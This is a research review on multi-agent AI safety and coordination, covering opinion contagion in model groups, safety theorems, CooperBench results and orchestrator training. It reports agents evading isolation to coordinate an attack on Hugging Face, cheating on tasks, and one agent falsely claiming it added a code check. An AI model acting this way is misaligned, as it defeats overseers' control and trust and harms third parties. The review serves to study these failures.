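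In experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, groups of Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, always returned to preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels, however many agents began on the other side. Groups of the same model favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly divided, but nearly always kept the latter when 90% of the agents started with it. The researchers also added agents that never changed their minds and later removed them. After the removal, the group kept its new opinion on the gender question but returned to its old one on energy.

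The formula implies that a group can get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma, about 60% for Google's Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, by which they mean only that a group holds an opinion against its own leaning. That opinion may be harmless, such as a preference for dogs, and people disagree about the right answer to many of the political questions.

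The agents also had no facts to consider, and the researchers turned reasoning off or down to a minimum in the models that offered it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a majority can override a mild preference, but not that it could persuade a well-trained agent to do something it would normally refuse. Still, De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models follow the majority more closely, so greater ability alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

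Bad conduct can also spread between agents that bargain with each other. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li and Acquisti (2026) studied agents that traded by email for separate owners. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. Receiving such an email multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65, which would raise a 10% chance to about 15%. Running low on stock had a similar effect. A model's success at trading did not predict how often it misbehaved.

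### Two safe agents can be unsafe together

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together, as two harmless medicines can be dangerous in combination. They also prove that there is no list of approved agents for which a pair is safe exactly when both its members are on the list. This does not rule out a very cautious list, which would exclude some dangerous pairs but also many harmless ones.

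The theorem's practical meaning depends on its definitions. An agent is unsafe if it ever asks its computer to run a program from some dangerous class. It is safe in isolation if it never does so when no other agent exists, whatever its starting instructions. An agent on its own receives no messages from other agents, so the definition leaves out what changes when it joins a group.

A developer could set a stricter requirement that an agent never make a dangerous request, whatever messages it receives. A group of such agents would be safe by Franco and Gershenson's main definition. But nobody can test an agent on every possible message, and Franco and Gershenson prove that even these agents can jointly produce a dangerous result through requests that aren't dangerous individually. If each owner monitors only their own agent, each may see too little to object.

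Testing the whole group at once would avoid this, but the number of combined states to check multiplies with each added agent, just as the number of joint actions does. Franco and Gershenson prove that a group can be extremely hard to check even when each member is simple enough to check completely on its own.

The theorem shows that such groups are possible, not that they are common. Franco and Gershenson prove that no procedure can determine in every case whether even a single agent is safe, if agents have no limits on time and memory. Developers already have to rely on incomplete tests of individuals, and they will have to do the same for groups.

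### Safety through organisation

Human institutions rarely depend on everyone being trustworthy. Companies have auditors, and journals have reviewers. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, argues that developers should likewise use separate duties, independent review and limits on information to get reliable results from unreliable agents.

In Waites's document-writing system, an agent called the Composer drafts a text from source documents. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft out of 100 without seeing the sources, so it can't excuse a weak explanation on the grounds that the evidence is good. Drafts that score below about 85 go back to the Composer. The software gives the Critic no way to open the sources, whatever its instructions, whereas a human reviewer could break a rule against looking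 at them.

The system finished 69% of 474 writing tasks. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and rejected 52% of them. In 98 projects with full reviews, the score the Critic gave rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last. One task was to summarise research literature, but the only material supplied was a list of search results. The Composer first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. It later produced a plain bibliography, which scored 28. It then refused to invent anything and suggested alternatives, and this response scored 85.

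This is weak evidence for the argument. Waites did not compare the system with a single agent doing all three jobs, and acknowledges that this comparison is needed. Tossing a coin would also produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that Waites treats as a sign of genuine checking. The evidence that quality improved is the Critic's own scores, and high final scores are expected because drafts go back until they score well enough. The Composer's instructions forbade fabrication, although Waites says that nobody instructed it to refuse. A person supervised the work throughout, and every agent was a Claude model.

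Srinivasan and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared several ways of organising the same team and ran each about 30 times per model on the sepsis task. Most of the obvious remedies did not reliably work. A group chat helped some models a little. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system.

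Combining two measures worked best. The project manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and shared them with every coder. It also made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. With both measures, teams of every model were as safe as single agents. These included single agents given an extra reminder about safety, so the reminder alone does not explain the improvement.

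Organisation can therefore make a group safer, but much depends on the kind of organisation. Waites divides information so that a checker can judge independently. In Shen and colleagues' teams, the division of work left nobody responsible for the whole. The safety lead partly reverses that division by giving one agent the broad view that an agent working alone already has. This remedy still depends on individual behaviour, because the lead must use its authority well.

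### Are safe members still worth having?

Advocates of building the individual first can reply that a safe group may need safe members, even if safe members are not enough. This is slightly overstated, because a group can sometimes tolerate an unsafe member, as a bank can tolerate a dishonest clerk if every payment needs a second signature. But the second signature gives little protection if both clerks are dishonest in the same way, and agents that run on the same model may well share their faults.

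The weaker reply, that safer members make group failures rarer, has more support. Shen and colleagues created 90 versions of their consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents, and told some of the agents to ignore ethics. The ethics score rose with the share of agents that were not given that instruction. The organisation's structure made much less difference.

A simple calculation also supports this reply. If each of ten agents independently has a 2% chance of starting something harmful, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If training halves each agent's chance, the group's falls to about 10%. But in a society of 1,000 agents, even a 0.1% chance for each means a 63% chance that at least one starts something harmful, so large societies also need a way to contain failures.

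Franco and Gershenson suggest asking whether a dangerous behaviour dies out or spreads once it appears, as epidemiologists do with a disease. Suppose each agent that misbehaves leads R others to do the same, on average. If R is below 1, one case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, including the first, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the behaviour can spread through much of the group. Developers can lower R by training agents to resist bad examples or limiting which agents can communicate. But Franco and Gershenson warn that relying on such a measure for long might produce agents better at hiding what they do.

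### Does group safety come too late?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides group failures into three types. Miscoordination happens when agents want the same result but their actions do not fit together, like the two robots in the corridor. Conflict happens when their goals differ, as in the public goods game. Collusion happens when agents cooperate when people need them not to. Improving individual ability does not help equally with all three. Better planners may avoid miscoordination but may also collude more effectively.

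Collusion can produce a society that nobody planned. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Together, the agents achieved things they could not have achieved alone. But many of them had started looking for ways to cheat on their assigned tasks before they found each other, so this was not a clean case of safe individuals forming an unsafe group.

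OpenAI's response included a plan to train individual models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*. This is sensible training for an individual, but OpenAI planned it after a group's behaviour had shown the need for it.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence may first appear across a network of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. If they are right, developers who wait for a generally intelligent individual before working on group safety will start too late. They propose that agents trade inside controlled markets, with records, reputations and human oversight. Their prediction is uncertain, because single models have become very broad and teams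 made almost no difference on average in Kim and colleagues' experiments. But groups need testing even if the prediction is wrong, since the teams that missed sepsis cases were teams of ordinary software agents.

Developers can start with individuals without leaving group safety too late, because they can test small groups while they are still improving the members. The members must work well enough for the results to be meaningful, and those in GPT-5-mini's teams did not. But an early test can't show how groups of later models will behave. In Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, teams of Opus 4.1 were only about 5 points worse than a single agent at catching sepsis, but the gap was 35 points with the later Opus 4.6. Developers would have to test groups again with each new model, before customers start connecting its copies to one another.

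## Can an agent built alone learn to work with others later?

Building the individual first makes sense only if engineers can later teach an agent that already works well alone to work with others. To do that well, the agent must work out what the others know and intend, share information while it is still useful, and do what it said it would do. With strangers, it must also settle on conventions, such as which side of a corridor to use. A solitary agent gets no practice at any of this, and practice with copies of itself has been a poor substitute for practice with others.

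### Partners who know the code

In the card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except its own. They share one score of up to 25 points, which they earn by building a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. They can tell one another about their cards only through a few hints. Bard and colleagues proposed the game as a test for AI in 2020. Agents trained by self-play reach superhuman scores with their training partners, but *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that they easily pick up private codes. One agent might hint "blue" to make its partner play the leftmost card.

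A smaller game shows why such codes fail with strangers. Suppose the receiver has two cards, only one of which is safe to play, and the sender can say only "red" or "blue". In one pair of agents, "red" has come to mean the left card and "blue" the right. Another pair uses the reverse code. Both pairs choose the safe card every time, but a sender from one pair and a receiver from the other would always choose the wrong card, even though guessing would be right half the time. All four agents are equally skilled, but each trained with a copy of itself, so it had no reason to prefer one code to the other and never met a partner that used a different one.

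In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where agents trained with copies of themselves did well together and badly with people. Researchers still use this version as a test. As *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) describes it, two chefs put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both earn the same reward. One kitchen is a narrow ring, where the chefs block each other unless they move round it in the same direction.

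### Training for strangers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, changed the training so that private codes no longer scored best. Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner the agent has never met. Suppose that in the small card game a safe play scores 1 point, and the sender may also point at the right card for a 0.1-point penalty. An agent playing with a copy of itself scores 1 by using a colour code and 0.9 by pointing, so it learns the code. Other-play swaps the partner's colours at random during training. The code then works half the time and scores 0.5 on average, while pointing still scores 0.9, so the agent learns to point.

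In Hanabi, agents trained this way scored higher with independently trained partners, and in preliminary trials they also did better with people than the best self-play agents did. But the designer has to know in advance which features of the task are interchangeable, which is easy for card colours and much harder for office work.

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) instead trains agents in a series, each learning the best response to the one before. Because the first agent has no signaling code, an arbitrary one is less likely to develop. However, researchers usually test such methods by pairing agents from separate runs of the same training method, so the partners haven't trained together but still share many design choices.

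Another approach is to train with partners that follow many different conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Overcooked in the ring-shaped kitchen with four kinds of agent. Only the agent trained on diverse conventions scored higher than an expert human partner, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Training with varied partners helps only if the variety covers what real partners do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that trained with a population of other agents and was then paired with a person who wanted to make tomato soup. The agent ignored the person's moves and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had all been trying to score points, so it had never encountered one that preferred tomatoes. In *Efficient Reinforcement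 Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025), playing Hanabi with unfamiliar partners was still a challenge.

These methods give weaker support for building the individual first than they seem to. They train an agent among varied partners, which is close to what people who would start with the society recommend. They don't show that engineers can repair an agent that has already learned a private code.

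### Mazes with half the map missing

Language models might not need the repair. They have learned from text that people wrote for each other, so any two of them share a language and many human conventions. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested how well this shared background helps models collaborate by giving 32 of them small mazes. Each model first solved mazes alone with a complete map. It then worked alone with two partial maps, which each hid about half the squares but together showed the whole maze. Finally, two copies of the model received one partial map each and had to agree on every move.

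The middle test gives one model both half-maps, which separates trouble combining information from trouble working with another agent. About a third of the models got worse on this test. Nearly all of them did worse again when they had to work with a copy, although the two copies had the same information between them. Small models trained to imitate larger ones declined the most.

The two-code problem occurred in one failed attempt, when two copies of Grok 3 exchanged coordinates, one giving the row first and the other the column first. Neither copy noticed the mismatch, because the start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) mean the same in either order. OpenAI's o3, which did much better, began by defining its coordinates, stating where the start was and asking for the missing squares. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained what the symbols on its map meant and little else.

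Having a stronger model handle the first few messages before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap. So part of the weaker models' trouble is starting the conversation well, which sounds easy to fix. But the stronger model had up to eight turns, and the best routes were only seven to nine steps long, so it may also have solved part of the task.

### Two programmers, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in real software work. The researchers took 12 open-source libraries and wrote groups of new features for them, along with tests and a solution showing that all the features in a group could coexist. In each of the 652 tasks, two agents each build one feature. They work on separate copies of the code, see only their own assignment and can message each other at any time. Afterwards the researchers merge the two sets of changes and run both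 features' tests on the result. A small model resolves trivial conflicts, such as different indentation. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Khatua and colleagues also tried larger groups on 46 of the tasks, and success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

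The single agent could see both assignments, so some loss was likely when the work was split. But a later version of the study by Khatua and colleagues shows that this can't be the main reason. Pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

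The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages to each other, which reduced the number of clashing edits but did not improve their success rate. Pairs that began with a plan had clashes 29% of the time, against 52% for the rest. But agents have to agree on more than who edits which lines. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use, so the merged program failed.

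Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged code. The other 26% were failures to communicate, such as not answering a direct question. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent warning its partner not to add two particular pieces of code because they would conflict, and the partner replying that it would add both.

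### Newer models

In May 2026 the project's website, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5. The agents could now exchange code through the version-control program Git. In a third arrangement, the agents shared a task list and notes, and a lead agent was responsible for combining the work.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, found 183 faulty tasks, in which the hidden tests required something the instructions had not asked for. In one task, a setting was named "compress" in the instructions but "compression" in the test. They were testing their own system, so they had an interest in which tasks counted, but they removed the same tasks for every arrangement.

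| GPT-5.5 | All 652 tasks | Without the 183 faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two equal agents | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| A lead and a member | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Equal pairs still succeeded less often than one agent, but no longer only half as often. Better models and Git probably each explain part of the improvement. Git also caused a new kind of failure. In 32% of the equal pairs, the agents copied from each other until both had the same code, which often removed one feature.

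Other recent models did not improve as much. Du and colleagues report that on 47 of the sound tasks, one agent running Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 26 times and an equal pair only 13 times. Social skill therefore does not reliably improve as models improve in general, or at least not as fast.

The led team is the first arrangement here to beat a single agent, and it did so without extra training. Its success depended heavily on its tools. In a smaller test, the full team passed 31 of 50 tasks, but without the shared notes it passed only 15 of 46. The lead also worked for about two minutes after the other agent had finished, which used up the time saved by dividing the work. CooperBench recorded no token counts, so some of the gain may have come from extra computation.

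### Training one agent to lead

The CooperBench researchers told Stanford HAI that better prompts will not solve the problem and that developers will have to train models to collaborate. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had already tried one form of such training with Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The model can act as an orchestrator, dividing a job among up to 100 subagents that it creates.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents' parameters fixed. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), this avoided the familiar problems of dividing credit among the agents and the instability of training several at once.

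The orchestrator still tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. Kimi's website gives the reward that Moonshot used against this:

reward = λ₁ × (subagents created) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result).

These are descriptions of the three terms, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term encourages the orchestrator to delegate. By itself, it would also encourage the orchestrator to create pointless subagents, so the second term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot reduced both weights to zero during training, after which only the final result counted.

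The training also measured time by the slowest subagent at each stage, plus the orchestrator's own steps. Suppose an orchestrator spends 5 steps assigning three searches that take 20, 30 and 40 steps. The job counts as 5 + 40 = 45 steps, while one agent doing the searches in turn would need 90. Adding a fourth subagent with nothing useful to do saves no time, but splitting the longest search in half between two subagents reduces the total to 35.

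Moonshot reports that the swarm worked up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent on broad searches. The swarm also scored 79.0 on WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts, compared with 72.7 for one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the model card for *Kimi K2.5* gives 78.4 for the swarm and 60.6 for one agent. But one agent that managed its context scored 74.9, so most of that gain didn't require a team. The swarm was also allowed many more steps in total.

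An agent that delegates more does not necessarily delegate better. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended on whether the orchestrator avoided repeated work and needless waiting.

Kimi K2.5 is good evidence that developers can add a coordinating skill to a model that already works alone. But the skill is narrow, because the subagents follow instructions and report back to the agent that created them. They don't have to work out an unfamiliar agent's conventions or keep commitments to a peer, which is where the agents in CooperBench failed. Other companies may have trained models in similar ways without publishing it. Of the developers whose industrial systems are covered in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent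 Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), only Kimi's had disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

### Rules that outlast the members

Du and colleagues left every model unchanged and let the team learn rules instead. When a problem keeps recurring, an agent proposes a rule, the team decides through an approval process whether to adopt it, and the software enforces it if adopted. In one project, agents kept breaking each other's code by changing the points where their parts connected. At step 12, they proposed a rule that such changes needed a check against the written specification and up-to-date tests. The team adopted it at step 21 and revised it twice, and the software applied it 211 times.

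Across three models and ten software projects, teams that made rules fully met 19.8% of the sets of requirements, compared with 14.1% for otherwise identical teams that did not. The rule-making teams used about 70% more tokens, but they still did better on the two models for which Du and colleagues stopped them at equal token use.

New agents that had never seen the original project passed 25.4% of the tests with no rules, 34.6% when they could read some rules and 41.2% when software also enforced them. In CooperBench, a pair of Claude Opus 4.6 agents with this system passed 28 of the 47 tasks, against 13 for a pair without it. The single agent passed 26, which is too close to 28 to tell which did better.

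An agent with weak social habits can still do useful work in a group with good rules, as many people do. But rules suit problems that recur, and someone with authority over the whole team has to enforce them. Two agents from different companies may face a problem that won't recur, with no one who has authority over both.

There may also be a conflict between being a good colleague and being a safe one. Khatua and colleagues suggest that developers train models to doubt claims they can't check, because users may try to mislead them. An agent whose partner is working on a separate copy of the code has to accept such claims or ignore its partner's work. Training it to be more trusting might improve its teamwork but make it easier to deceive. OpenAI responded to its agents' attack on Hugging Face by planning to train for less trust. Agents would need to trust each other less if they made claims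 their partners could check, for example by pasting in a piece of the finished code.

### Adding company in stages

Developers could compromise between the two orders by building the agent alone, then putting it among others it does not have to work with, then in a pair, and finally in a team. They would move it to the next stage only after it passed tests suited to the current one.

An agent working alone should do its task reliably and be able to combine divided information when it has all the pieces. Davidson and colleagues' test with two half-maps measures the ability to combine information, and a model that fails it is not ready for a partner. People who would start with the society think a lone learner will run out of new challenges and may pick up habits that are hard to undo, such as distrusting every report.

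The next stage might be several programming agents on one project, each with its own job. Developers should measure how much the other agents change the original agent's results, and how much it changes theirs. Testing each agent's work separately misses the second effect. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) points out that every agent's work can look correct until someone merges it, so it scores the merged program. The other agents should also be able to react to the original agent, as the restaurants did to phantom bookings in Trivedi and colleagues' example.

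When developers test pairs of agents, they need to separate poor individual work from poor coordination. Suppose each agent builds its own feature correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other. Both features will be right 64% of the time, so if the pair succeeds on only 30% of its tasks, individual programming errors don't explain the 34-point gap. Developers can also check whether the merged code matches what the agents promised each other. The agent should be tested with a copy of itself, then with models from other developers, then with people, because success with a copy may depend on conventions that other partners don't share. Critics of building the individual first expect the largest drop when the partner wants something the agent has never seen anyone want, as in the tomato soup example.

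In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for simulated robots, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady, while one weak model dropped from 16.9% to 7.7%. This result is more favorable to building the individual first than the steep decline in CooperBench, because the abler agents in CoCoBench handled larger teams better.

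Developers should test whether a team still works when they replace some of its members, and whether every member contributes. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) use access controls to keep roles apart, warning that an agent may quietly do another's job when only its instructions define its role. Comparisons also need many runs. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026), two versions of a system got different results on 26 of 100 tasks, and each version did better on 13 of them. A developer who looked at only a few of those tasks could easily have concluded that one version was better.

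A team built by one company shares an owner and a goal, so passing this last stage is weak evidence of how its members will treat agents that serve someone else. People who would start with the society expect the staged approach to fail there, because norms, reputations and penalties take time to develop and no single developer can supply them. Developers could begin testing for this failure with small groups of agents that have different owners and can gain by letting the others do the work, as in the public goods game.
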